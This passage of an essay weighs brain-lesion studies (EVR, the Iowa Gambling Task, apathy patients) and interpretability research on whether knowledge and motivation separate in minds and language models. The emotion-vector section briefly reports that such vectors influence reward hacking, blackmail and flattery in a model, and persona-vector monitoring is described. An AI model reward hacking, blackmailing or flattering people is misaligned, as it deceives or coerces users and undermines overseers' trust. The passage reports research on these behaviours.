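In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, who had been prudent and responsible at home and at work. When he was 35, surgeons removed a brain tumour, and he was left with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) report in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that he then lost his job because he had become unreliable and disorganised, and started a business that went bankrupt. His long marriage ended, he had a short relationship with a disreputable partner, and he eventually had to move in with his parents. Eslinger and Damasio reported that he could spend hours trying to choose a restaurant, comparing menus and seating plans and driving past to see how busy each one was, and still not decide.

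Damasio, in *Descartes' Error* (1994), gives a fuller account of a patient he calls Elliot, evidently the same man. Friends warned Elliot about his business partner, but he went ahead with the venture and lost all his savings. Psychologists could find almost nothing wrong with him. His IQ was in the superior range, and his memory, language and attention were intact. He also did well on tests that people with frontal damage usually fail. In one, the patient sorts cards by colour, shape or number, and the examiner changes the rule without saying so. Most people with frontal damage keep using the old rule, but Elliot switched easily.

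He might still have lost his knowledge of how social situations work. To find out, Saver and Damasio (1991), in *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge*, gave him five tests, which Damasio describes in his book:

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generating options | Suggest ways out of four awkward situations, such as having broken a spouse's flowerpot | As good as the comparison group |
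| Awareness of consequences | Describe how four tempting situations would unfold, such as a bank teller handing over too much money | Better than the comparison group |
| Means to an end | Fill in the steps by which people in ten stories reach a social goal, such as making friends in a new neighbourhood | "Impeccable", in Damasio's word |
| Predicting outcomes | Look at 30 cartoons and choose the likeliest next picture from three | As good as the comparison group |
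| Moral reasoning | Decide whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife, and justify the answer | Between stages 4 and 5 on a five-stage scale |

The result on the last test was excellent. According to figures Damasio cites, only 11% of middle-class American men reach stage 5 by age 36.

The test of consequences matters most here. The examiner asked the patient to say how the story might go on and what the character would be thinking, and the score depended on how often the answers took consequences into account. The examiner didn't ask what the consequences would be, so EVR thought of them without prompting, and he did so more often than healthy people did.

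At the end of one session, EVR had produced a long list of workable options. He smiled and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" Damasio suspected EVR's lack of emotion explained this. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, EVR had said that subjects which once stirred him no longer caused any reaction. Damasio thought EVR could not give his options different values, which left his "decision-making landscape hopelessly flat". This closely resembles the flat utility function described earlier.

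If EVR had valued all outcomes equally, that would explain his trouble choosing restaurants but not his bankruptcy, because he would have had no reason to insist on a business venture against his friends' advice. He also remarried against his family's wishes and collected junk. He apparently had preferences, often strong enough to act on, but they no longer matched what he knew about the consequences of his actions.

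Damasio also noted the tests' limits. Only the moral test required EVR to choose anything. The tests were almost entirely verbal and stopped after one answer, whereas in real life every choice leads to a response from other people and then to another choice. The results show that he still had the knowledge and could retrieve it, but they are little evidence of how he used it.

### Four decks of cards

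Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues devised a card game, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task, to study this kind of failure in the laboratory (*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, 1994). The player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins some money, but some also carry a loss. The player doesn't know how the decks differ or when the game will end.

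| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy people try all the decks, tend to prefer A and B at first, and gradually move to C and D. EVR and other patients with similar damage kept going back to A and B. Later studies confirmed this result. Schneider and Koenigs cite a study of 344 patients in which poor performance on the task was most strongly associated with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

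In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara and colleagues looked more closely at what the players knew. They measured the skin conductance of ten healthy people and six patients during the game. Skin conductance rises with slight sweating, a common sign of emotional arousal. After 20 cards, and then after every ten, they stopped the game and asked the players what they thought was going on.

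The healthy players began to show a rise in skin conductance just before they took a card from a bad deck. They also began to avoid those decks, apparently before they could say why. Seven of the ten eventually worked out which decks were good and which bad, and the other three still chose well. None of the six patients showed the rise before choosing. Three of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

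Bechara and colleagues explained the results with Damasio's "somatic marker" hypothesis. On this account, after an option has hurt people, considering it again produces a bodily signal that steers them away before they finish reasoning. The patients had lost this signal, and for three of them, knowing the right answer did not make up for its loss.

Of the people in this research, these three patients come closest to showing a clean separation of knowledge and choice. They knew what the decks did and had been told to win as much as they could, but they kept taking cards that lost them money. However, three is a very small sample, and the result depends on how well a few spoken answers captured what they knew and when they knew it.

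### Whether the players knew more than they said

Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game with healthy people for *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004) and asked much more detailed questions. After each block of cards, players rated every deck and estimated what it would pay. By this measure, players who chose well nearly always knew enough to explain their choices, and often knew it earlier than Bechara's questions had suggested. A signal from the body may therefore not be needed to explain how healthy people learn to avoid the bad decks.

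This is a serious problem for the claim that healthy players choose well before they know why. It is less of a problem for the claim that the patients' choices didn't follow their knowledge, because Maia and McClelland didn't test any patients. If anything, it makes the three patients more puzzling, since conscious knowledge seems to guide healthy players quite well, and those three had the knowledge but didn't act on it.

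Another explanation is the order of the cards. Bechara's deck B has no loss until the ninth card, so a player who takes eight cards from it wins $800, twice as much as from eight cards of deck D. The ninth card wins $100 but loses $1,250, which leaves the player $350 down. Players who prefer B at first therefore have good reason to, and they later have to abandon a preference they learned from playing.

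In a simple test of reversal learning, one of two cards pays and the other doesn't, and the experimenter swaps them once the player has learned which is which. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found in 2003 that patients with ventromedial damage were slow to change their choices after the swap. In *Different underlying impairments in decision-making following ventromedial and dorsolateral frontal lobe damage in humans* (2005), they rearranged the Iowa decks so that the bad ones showed their heavy losses early. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. Patients with damage higher up and further to the side of the frontal lobes did badly with both arrangements.

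The patients can therefore avoid a long-run loss if they don't first have to unlearn a liking for the deck that causes it. This is hard to reconcile with Bechara's original view that they are insensitive to future consequences, but it doesn't remove the gap between knowledge and choice. A player who says that deck B is bad and then takes a card from it still isn't acting on what he knows. The gap may be narrower than it first seemed, with patients failing to act on new knowledge only when it conflicts with an old preference.

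An experiment described by Schneider and Koenigs fits this account well. Reber and colleagues (2017) let people eat their fill of a food and then offered them a choice. Healthy people mostly switched to something else, but patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing the same food, even though they presumably remembered eating their fill of it.

Not every case fits this pattern. *Impaired social response reversal* (2000) describes a patient, J.S., who became aggressive and antisocial after an injury to the right frontal lobe. He had no difficulty with reversal learning, so a deficit there can't explain his behaviour. But he had trouble recognising anger and disgust in people's faces, and judging when somebody in a story would feel embarrassed or had behaved badly. He may therefore have behaved badly partly because he could no longer predict how people would react.

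### Whether the knowledge is really intact

Other patients besides J.S. seem to have impaired social knowledge. *Impairment of Social Perception Associated With Lesions of the Prefrontal Cortex* used a test in which people watch short scenes from real life and answer questions about them, such as how two people are related. As its title indicates, patients with frontal damage had difficulty with these judgements. Cartoons and written stories like those used to test EVR contain far fewer misleading details than a real conversation.

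The most direct challenge to EVR's results comes from Peters and colleagues (2017), whose work Schneider and Koenigs also review. They asked patients with ventromedial damage to suggest ways to handle situations such as an angry friend at a party or a restaurant bill they couldn't pay. The patients came up with fewer valid options than the comparison groups, whereas EVR had performed normally on a very similar test. In other studies, patients imagined events less far into the future than healthy people did, and had more trouble picturing future or imaginary scenes at all. A person who can't picture next year may well neglect it, but that would be a failure of prediction, which the inertness claim does not concern.

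Some of the disagreement may come from differences between patients. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is not a single structure with clear borders, and tumours, strokes, burst blood vessels and head injuries damage different parts of it. The evidence about emotion is also mixed, perhaps for the same reason. All twelve of the patients Damasio had studied by 1994 had flat emotions and made poor decisions. Schneider and Koenigs cite a later study in which patients responded normally when researchers tried to put them in different moods, although they reported more negative feelings in general. In another study they cite, patients felt normal regret after losing a gamble. Schneider and Koenigs suggest that regret may depend on whether the damage extends further to the side.

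So it is no longer believable that this kind of damage generally takes away only motivation and leaves knowledge untouched. Many patients know less than they seemed to, and most still have plenty of preferences, though these are often inconsistent. In the studies that Schneider and Koenigs review, patients were less consistent than healthy people in simple preferences among foods, colours or famous people. They were also more likely to prefer A to B and B to C, but then choose C over A. No single utility function describes choices like these, so these patients don't fit any row of the earlier table, even the flat one.

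These cases still support a narrower claim, that people can know the consequences of a choice without being guided by them. EVR could describe consequences better than most people, and the three card players could name the bad decks. Each had knowledge that should have been enough to guide their choices, but it didn't. One good case would be enough to show that this can happen. But all of these cases rest on what patients said, and people can say the right thing about a situation without understanding it as fully as someone who deals with it well.

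### Sitting still until someone asks

Damage to the basal ganglia can produce a more complete loss of motivation. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes a syndrome called loss of psychic self-activation. People who have it hardly speak or move of their own accord, show little emotion, and may say their minds are empty. But they can respond when somebody asks them a question or gives them a task, and they become inactive again when the prompting stops.

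Their patient, LD, was a 26-year-old kitchen worker who spent 15 days in a coma after a heroin overdose. When he woke up, he didn't talk or start any activity unless someone stimulated him. He knew that he was ill but didn't complain about it. He spoke so quietly and quickly that people could barely understand him, but he could speak louder for a while when asked.

LD also had trouble with planning, memory and concentration, so he was not an example of intact knowledge. But his motivation largely recovered without a comparable recovery in his thinking. Three years after the overdose, he was choosing films to watch, going shopping and having dreams again. His scores for lack of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75% since the first psychiatric assessment, at 15 months, while most of his cognitive scores had hardly changed.

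Other patients had only one of these losses. Riveros and colleagues cite one with damage to the lower part of the pallidum, a structure within the basal ganglia, who lost his drive but could still plan and reason normally. Another, with damage to the upper part, planned badly but did not become inactive. Together they are better evidence than a single patient. If people lost their drive only when their thinking became bad enough, the first patient would have kept his. But such cases are rare, and the damage is never neatly confined to one function.

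### Grip force and money

A patient who sits still all day might be unable to make an effort, might not understand what he could gain from it, or might understand and not care. Liane Schmidt and colleagues (2008) tried to tell these apart in *Disconnecting force from money*. They tested 13 patients who had lost self-activation after damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. They compared them with 13 Parkinson's patients who were not taking their medication, because Parkinson's also affects the basal ganglia and often causes apathy.

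Everyone squeezed a hand grip in two tasks. In one, the researchers told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, a picture showed how much money was at stake, and the harder they squeezed, the larger the share they won. The researchers also measured skin conductance to see whether the sums produced any emotional response.

The patients without self-activation adjusted their force as well as the Parkinson's patients did when the researchers told them how hard to squeeze, so they had the strength and could control it. Their skin conductance also responded to the money as it did in the Parkinson's patients. But they squeezed about as hard for a small sum as for a large one, whereas the Parkinson's patients squeezed harder when there was more to win.

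Damasio attributes EVR's behavior to a missing emotional reaction, but Schmidt's patients apparently did react to the money, judging by their skin responses, and this reaction did not affect what their hands did. Noticing a larger reward, or even being slightly excited by it, is therefore not enough to make a person work harder for it. Skin conductance is a crude measure of how much someone values something, so these patients may still have cared less about the money than their skin responses suggest.

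The contrast with instructions is harder to interpret, because doing what an experimenter says also takes some kind of motivation, if only a habit of going along with requests. The patients had kept this motivation but lost the ability to adjust their effort to a reward.

### A drug that brought the reward back

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a patient whose apathy doctors could partly reverse. KD, aged 41, had been outgoing until small strokes damaged his globus pallidus on both sides. He recovered physically within days, and his IQ was normal. But he lost his job and didn't claim unemployment benefit. He had loved his music system, yet after moving house he never set it up because he "couldn't be bothered". He spent most of the day sitting at home until his flatmates came back and cooked. He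 knew he had changed but showed little concern, and he did not seem depressed.

In one of the researchers' tests, KD watched a light turn from red to amber to green and had to look towards a target as soon as it went green. The reward in pence depended on how many milliseconds, t, he took after the green light:

reward = 150 × e^(−t/100)

Looking 50 milliseconds after the light turned green earned about 91p, and looking 250 milliseconds after earned about 12p. Looking before green brought a 10p fine. People need roughly 200 milliseconds to start an eye movement, so anyone who waits for green wins very little. To win more, a player has to start early and risk the fine. Healthy people did this on 42% of trials, and KD did it on 8%.

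In the other test, the target appeared on the left or the right, and only one side paid. The paying side changed without warning after ten to fourteen trials. Healthy people were slightly faster towards the side that paid, while KD was equally fast towards both.

The researchers then gave him levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, a chemical involved in learning and motivation. After several months they stopped the levodopa for four weeks, then started him on ropinirole, which acts directly on the cells that respond to dopamine.

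| | Early eye movements | Average winnings per trial | Time saved towards the paying side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 42% | 18p | 13 ms |
| KD, untreated | 8% | 14p | 1 ms |
| KD on levodopa | 33% | 23p | 36 ms |
| KD after four weeks without drugs | Much lower again | 14p | No reliable difference |
| KD on ropinirole | 45% | 27p | 25 ms |

On ropinirole he also talked more freely, took more interest in what was going on around him, and found a job. His score on two scales of apathy fell from 8 out of 12 to 4, which is within the normal range.

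The period without drugs is the most informative part. By then KD had done both tests many times, so he had plenty of chance to learn how they worked, and he's unlikely to have forgotten this in four weeks. Yet he stopped taking risks for the larger rewards, and started again when the treatment resumed. Adam and colleagues consider whether the drug had only helped him learn which actions paid, but they think it probably also made him more willing to make an effort. Practice alone can't explain the results either. It should have made him faster towards both sides, but on levodopa he became faster towards the side that paid and slower towards the side that didn't.

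These results still call for caution because KD was one man and knew when he was taking a drug. The tests recorded his eye movements, not what he knew about the rewards, so they can't fully separate a lack of interest in the money from a failure to keep track of which side was paying. He might also have been unwilling to risk a fine in the traffic-light test, although the other test carried no fine and gave a similar result. The treatment also doesn't work for everyone. LD's doctors gradually raised his levodopa to 750 milligrams a day and saw no change.

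Despite those limits, KD is probably the best single human illustration of the inertness claim. The drug changed how much his existing knowledge affected what he did, without giving him any new information about music systems or unemployment benefit.

### Apathy in more common illnesses

Injuries like KD's are very rare, but apathy is common in Parkinson's disease, dementia and depression. Researchers have used tests like Schmidt's to find out which part of motivation fails in each.

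In *Why Don't You Try Harder?* (2011), Cléry-Melin, Schmidt and colleagues gave a similar grip test to 22 people in hospital with severe depression and 26 healthy people. When the stake rose from one cent to one euro, the healthy group's force rose by 17.1 percentage points and the patients' by 0.4. The patients nevertheless said they had tried harder when more money was at stake. For a given amount of force, a larger reward made the effort feel lighter to healthy people and heavier to the patients. The patients could still increase their effort, since they squeezed a little harder after seeing an emotional picture, whether pleasant or unpleasant.

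The money was imaginary for both groups because the ethics committee thought it unfair to pay patients less for being ill. Even so, the patients noticed when the stake was higher and felt that they were responding to it, and only the force of their grip stayed the same. An observer would have said that they didn't want the larger reward, but the patients would probably have disagreed.

Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociation of reward and effort sensitivity in methcathinone-induced Parkinsonism*, measured sensitivity to reward separately from sensitivity to effort. They tested seven people whose use of a home-made stimulant had poisoned parts of the basal ganglia with manganese. On each trial, participants saw a tree with 1 to 15 apples and decided whether the apples were worth a squeeze of a given strength. The researchers calculated how many apples each person needed to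 accept half the offers at each level of effort, and the patients needed more than 18 healthy people did. But when the researchers calculated how much effort each person would make for a given number of apples, the two groups did not differ reliably.

Chong and colleagues conclude that the patients had become less sensitive to reward but no more put off by effort. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Both measures come from the same yes-or-no answers, so it is odd that only one changed, and with seven patients the study could easily have missed a real difference in the other. It is clearer that the patients could weigh rewards against effort, and changed their answers when either one changed. The damage had changed how much reward they needed for the effort to be worthwhile.

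In laboratory tests, researchers tell people what to do, which may hide the very problem that apathetic people have. Batrancourt, Lecouturier and colleagues (*Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*, 2019) therefore put people in a furnished waiting room, encouraged them to make themselves at home, and filmed them for seven minutes. The room contained games, magazines, and food and drink that each person liked. Fourteen healthy people looked round and then found something to do. Fourteen people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that mostly attacks the frontal lobes, spent most of the time doing nothing. These patients had also lost a good deal of general mental ability, so their inactivity doesn't show that they knew what they could do and didn't care. But many of them would presumably have picked up a magazine if someone had asked them to, so a test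 with instructions could have missed their inactivity.

### Moral judgement without motivation

Philosophers have used the patients with ventromedial damage to argue about motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right must be at least slightly motivated to do it. On this view, someone who says she ought to return a lost wallet but feels no inclination to do so either doesn't mean it or doesn't understand the word "ought". McDowell holds a similar view, that a kind person can be moved simply by how she sees a situation.

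Adina Roskies argues in *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?* (2003) that people like EVR are counterexamples to the view that moral judgements are intrinsically motivating. They still speak and reason about right and wrong as normally as they did before their injuries, as EVR's score on the moral reasoning test shows, so they still understand moral words and presumably mean what they say. But they often fail to act on their moral judgements, and they lack the bodily responses that usually go with being moved. On her view, moral judgement normally causes motivation through particular connections in the brain, and an injury that cuts them leaves the judgement intact. The link is only a fact about how healthy brains work, like the link between believing a building is on fire and wanting to get out.

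Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine reply in *Internalism and the Evidence from Psychopaths and "Acquired Sociopaths"* (2008) that internalism concerns a person's judgement about what she herself should do in the situation she is in. EVR's tests asked what a character in a story should do. Someone can answer such a question correctly without judging, when he is in that situation himself, that he ought to do the same. Kennett and Fine also doubt that the patients lack moral motivation in particular. EVR was unreliable and imprudent, but losing one's savings isn't a moral failing, and a weak physical reaction to pictures of disasters doesn't show indifference to right and wrong.

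EVR's remark supports them. After listing his options, he said he still wouldn't know what to do, so he may never have reached a judgement that could motivate him. Roskies could answer that a man who can work out what somebody else should do about a bank teller's mistake can surely work out what he should do himself. But that assumes his reasoning reaches a conclusion in real life, and Damasio thought it broke down at that point.

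Many internalists would accept these cases and keep a weaker version of their thesis. Michael Smith, for example, holds that people who judge an action right will be motivated to do it unless they are being irrational. EVR's decisions were irrational by almost any standard, so he is not a counterexample. Roskies objects that the weaker version has very little content unless somebody can explain rationality without mentioning motivation. Otherwise, every unmotivated person counts as irrational, and no patient could refute the claim.

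Kennett and Fine have the stronger argument about EVR, because his tests don't show that he made the judgements Roskies's argument requires. That dispute matters less to the inertness claim, which is about predictions rather than moral judgements. KD and Schmidt's patients are more relevant to it. Knowing that a harder squeeze wins more money involves no judgement about what is right, so an internalist can accept everything Schmidt found.

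### Losing motivation and never having had it

All these patients once had both knowledge and motivation. Before his injury, EVR had 35 years to learn how people behave, and he was careful and cared how things turned out. What he wanted must have influenced what he noticed, whom he listened to and which mistakes he remembered. The knowledge he kept after the injury was therefore acquired while he was motivated, whereas a network trained only to predict learns from text that people wrote.

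Brain injuries early in life suggest that a child who isn't moved by consequences in the normal way may never learn much about them. Damasio describes a patient, first reported by Ackerly and Benton in 1948, whose frontal lobes were severely damaged around birth. He was not stupid, but he never learned to behave normally with other people, and neither reward nor punishment seemed to affect him. Later researchers studied two adults who had been injured before they were 16 months old. Unlike EVR, both reasoned poorly about social and moral questions. A language model can't depend on being moved by consequences to learn about them, because it learns a great deal about them without experiencing any.

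The patients also kept more motivation than descriptions of them suggest. KD ate the meals that his flatmates cooked, and LD had compulsions to count and check things. Schmidt's patients squeezed when she asked them to. No injury described here produced a person who knew a great deal and preferred nothing, and someone in that condition would probably not survive for long without constant care. The cases show that the connection between particular knowledge and particular actions can weaken or break, but none shows the complete absence of preference that LawZero hopes to achieve.

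Like a patient who acts only when asked, a language model produces nothing until someone prompts it, and it stops when the instructions stop. But the patient could start things by himself before his injury, while a model without a scaffold has no program that would call it again. Language models also sometimes state the better action and take another, much as the three card players did. These similarities in behaviour don't show whether the causes are alike.

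The patients count against the strong assumption that anything intelligent enough to understand an action's consequences must also be inclined to act accordingly. They are much weaker evidence about how often training will produce understanding without that inclination, because brain damage and training on text have almost nothing in common. Adam and colleagues could tell what KD had lost by comparing him with healthy people and with the outgoing man he used to be. A base model has no earlier state of that kind, so researchers who want to know whether it has preferences have to examine the network itself.

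## Whether knowledge and goals can be told apart inside a network

Anyone with a network's weights can read and change any number it computes. This access makes two tests possible, and the Othello researchers used both. Probing tests whether the activations contain a piece of information. Steering alters the activations to test whether the network uses that information.

It takes more evidence to establish that a network has a goal. If steering makes a program choose differently, researchers may have changed what it prefers, or only what it expects. In the earlier choice between actions A and B, the program picks A because A is likelier to win and it prefers winning. Swapping the two probabilities makes it pick B, and so does swapping the utilities of a win and a loss, so its choice alone can't show which pair the researchers altered. Its predictions can:

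| What researchers swap | Program's choice | Action it predicts is likelier to win |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | A |
| The probabilities | B | B |
| The utilities | B | A |

A program in the bottom row still predicts that A is more likely to win, but it picks B because it now prefers to lose. To show that a network has a goal separate from its knowledge, researchers need to change its choice without changing its predictions.

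### A chess model that estimates how good the players are

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models learned to predict each game's list of moves one character at a time, without being given the board or the rules. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won roughly two-thirds of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program. Memorization doesn't explain this, because all 100 of its games in a sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

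A linear probe correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for a probe on a network with random weights. To test whether the model used this internal board, Karvonen chose a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. The list of moves stayed the same, so the piece was missing only from the model's internal board. After this change, 92% of the model's moves were legal on a board without the piece, compared with 40.5% when Karvonen left the activations alone.

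The model had also learned something about the players. Karvonen trained another probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from much stronger players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a random network. The model received only moves, so it must have inferred the players' skill from how they played, much as an ideal predictor would infer what kind of player Anna was.

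To steer with this estimate, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The result is a list of numbers that can be added to the model's activations or subtracted from them. The larger model then played 5,000 games against Stockfish in each condition, with these win rates:

| Start of the game | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
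|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Games that began with twenty random moves looked like games between bad players, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. The unchanged model then played badly too, although it was capable of much better moves. Increasing the skill level represented inside the model made it win 2.6 times as often, without further chess training.

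The skill estimate passes both tests and affects how often the model wins, but it is a belief about the players. Weak players want to win as much as strong ones do, so raising the estimate changes how well the model's moves serve that aim, not the aim itself. The fall to 11.9% is harder to interpret, since a bad player and a player trying to lose would both lose most of their games. Positions where a single move loses at once could distinguish them, because a player trying to lose would nearly always make that move, while a bad player would make it only sometimes.

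It might be impossible to find a direction for the players' aim in this model. Training a probe requires examples that differ in the quantity being probed, and nearly everyone who plays on Lichess is presumably trying to win. A network also doesn't need to keep track of something that never varies. It could build the aim into how it predicts every move, leaving no separate quantity to read or steer.

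### Directions for character and emotion

Human writing contains people with all sorts of characters and aims, so a model of it has more reason to represent them. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic applied a similar subtraction to character traits. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, their method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. It collects activations associated with the trait, and the difference between two groups' averages gives a "persona vector", v. Steering replaces an activation h with

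h + αv

A negative α suppresses the trait. Developers can also monitor a model by measuring how far its activations lie along v, and use steering to counteract unwanted character changes from further training.

A trait such as politeness doesn't determine which outcomes someone prefers. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, came closer to measuring preferences by looking at choices. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics. They then averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. The vectors this produced respond to more than emotional vocabulary. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, the readings changed with the dose even though the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

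The researchers then asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and turned its answers into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

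To test whether the vectors affected the choices, the researchers steered half of the activities by adding one vector at a time to the activations at the words describing them, and left the other half alone. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being chosen would be chosen about 77% of the time after gaining 212 points, and about 15% of the time after losing 303. Across 35 emotions, the original correlations were good predictors of the effects of steering.

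These effects on the model's stated preferences are large, but the choices alone don't show which row of the earlier table the effects belong to. Adding "blissful" to the words "format data into tables" may make the model favour the activity. It may also make the model represent the activity as more pleasant than it is, while its preference for pleasant activities stays the same. Hume's man changes in the same way when he learns that a fruit tastes bad and stops wanting it. The model was also only choosing between the letters A and B, although Sofroniew and colleagues report that the vectors influence conduct too, including reward hacking, blackmail and flattery.

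The way the researchers found these vectors makes a clean division between knowledge and motivation less likely. They extracted the vectors from stories about invented characters, where representing a character's desperation helps the model predict what she will do. The same representation also affects what the assistant does. It therefore seems to serve as knowledge when the model writes about the character and as something like motivation when the model speaks as the assistant. The robot arm was different because its goal was in a photograph that anyone could remove.

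The vectors are also active too briefly to be lasting goals. They represent whichever emotion is relevant at the current point in the text, no matter whose it is, and the researchers found no persistent activity that represents the assistant's own mood. The model can still keep track of a character's emotional state by using its activations from earlier in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

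### Naming the best button and pressing another

Some patients with frontal damage could say which decks of cards were bad but still chose from them. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured a similar gap in Gemma2, a family of fairly small language models from Google. The model had 50 presses on coloured buttons to collect as much reward as it could, and each button gave a random reward around an unknown average.

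A standard strategy for this game, called UCB, gives each button a score:

score = average reward so far + bonus for having few presses

In an example from the researchers' data, a red button had averaged a reward of 1.13 over three presses, so its score was 1.13 + √(1/3) = 1.71. A green button had averaged 0.54 over four presses, so its score was 0.54 + √(1/4) = 1.04. The player first tries any untested buttons, then presses the one with the highest score.

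The researchers told the largest model, which has 27 billion adjustable values, to write out this strategy, calculate the scores and act on them. Over 64 games, the model identified the right button in its written reasoning 87% of the time. But when its reasoning was right, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (64% in the paper's introduction).

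The model preferred buttons that had given high rewards, which a model that didn't care about reward would have no reason to do. This counts against the conclusion that it knew what to do but lacked the motivation. By the researchers' definitions, the best button and the best one already tried can differ only while some button is untested, so the model mainly failed to explore. When the researchers had every button tried at the start, the same model came close to UCB's results.

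The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, had a different fault. When the history showed one button pressed many times, the model pressed that button again up to 96% of the time, regardless of the reward. Schmied and colleagues suggest that this tendency comes from pre-training. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, and a repeated pattern in text is likely to continue.

They then used reinforcement learning on the two smaller models, rewarding them for what their presses earned. Both models got closer to the best possible results. The smallest one tried about 12 percentage points more of the buttons, and its tendency to repeat the most common one weakened, although it remained strong when the history was very repetitive. A bonus for pressing untested buttons raised the share it tried from about 50% to 70%. In noughts and crosses, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, its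 average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75.

Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the gap between knowing and doing. The evidence is indirect, because the 87% and 21% figures come from the largest model and the improvements from the smaller ones. Imitation also helped the smallest model, which did about as well as a UCB player after training on examples of that player's choices, without any reward. If copying an expert is enough to close the gap, the model probably lacked skill rather than motivation.

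The result still matters for anyone who judges a model by its reasoning. A written calculation is more text for the model to continue, and the next output can contradict it. But this gap between reasoning and action isn't fixed in language models. A model that completes tasks lasting many hours, as GPT-5.6 Sol does, must usually act on what it has worked out.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

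*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about what every capable agent must contain, which experiments on a few models can't show. The theorem concerns an agent that has to achieve many different goals in fixed surroundings, whereas Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem concerned an agent that keeps doing well while experimenters alter its surroundings.

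The agent is a rule that takes a goal and everything that has happened so far, and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one situation and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ, which means that it achieves each goal at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. Let P be the true probability that an action in one situation leads to another. From the agent's choices alone, one can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

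|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose a lever opens a door half the time. If the agent can handle goals with 101 steps and does at least 90% as well as possible, the estimate of that probability is off by at most 0.075. With 1,001 steps, it is off by at most 0.024. Even if the agent does only a tenth as well as possible at that length, the error is at most 0.071.

In the proof, the agent must pull the lever 100 times and can aim for either at most r door openings or more than r. If r is 10, "more than 10" is the easier target, and a good agent will choose it. As r rises, the agent eventually switches to "at most r", near the middle of the range of results it should expect. If it switches at about 70, the door opens on about 70% of pulls. Repeating this for every situation, action and result recovers the whole world model.

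The proof assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its situation and that the rules of its world don't change. Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents in a random artificial world with 20 situations and 5 actions. The recovered model was accurate on average, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. To reach a situation in one step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to get it there, but not how likely that is. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be perfect at its task even though an observer can't determine the probabilities from its choices.

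Under the theorem, an agent capable of achieving many goals must have a world model. But having a good world model does not make something an agent. For example, someone could run the recovery method on an agent and save the resulting probabilities in a file. The file would be as good a world model as the one in the agent, but it would never do anything. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting models from capable agents to improve safety, and note that some safety proposals call for a passive oracle, which is essentially a world model, instead of an agent.

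The agent in the theorem also has no goal of its own, since its user supplies one. The theorem wouldn't apply to an agent that pursued a single aim whatever it was told, because that agent would fail when told to do the opposite. The theorem therefore describes the kind of system Christiano had in mind, which a user can redirect by changing the question. It doesn't show whether the goal and the knowledge are in separate parts of the network. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model in any particular way, such as for planning.

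### Doubts about measuring goals

Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour is harder than inferring its world model. Richens and colleagues note that even when the world model is known, one can fully determine an agent's goals only by observing how it acts in several environments. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goals objectively.

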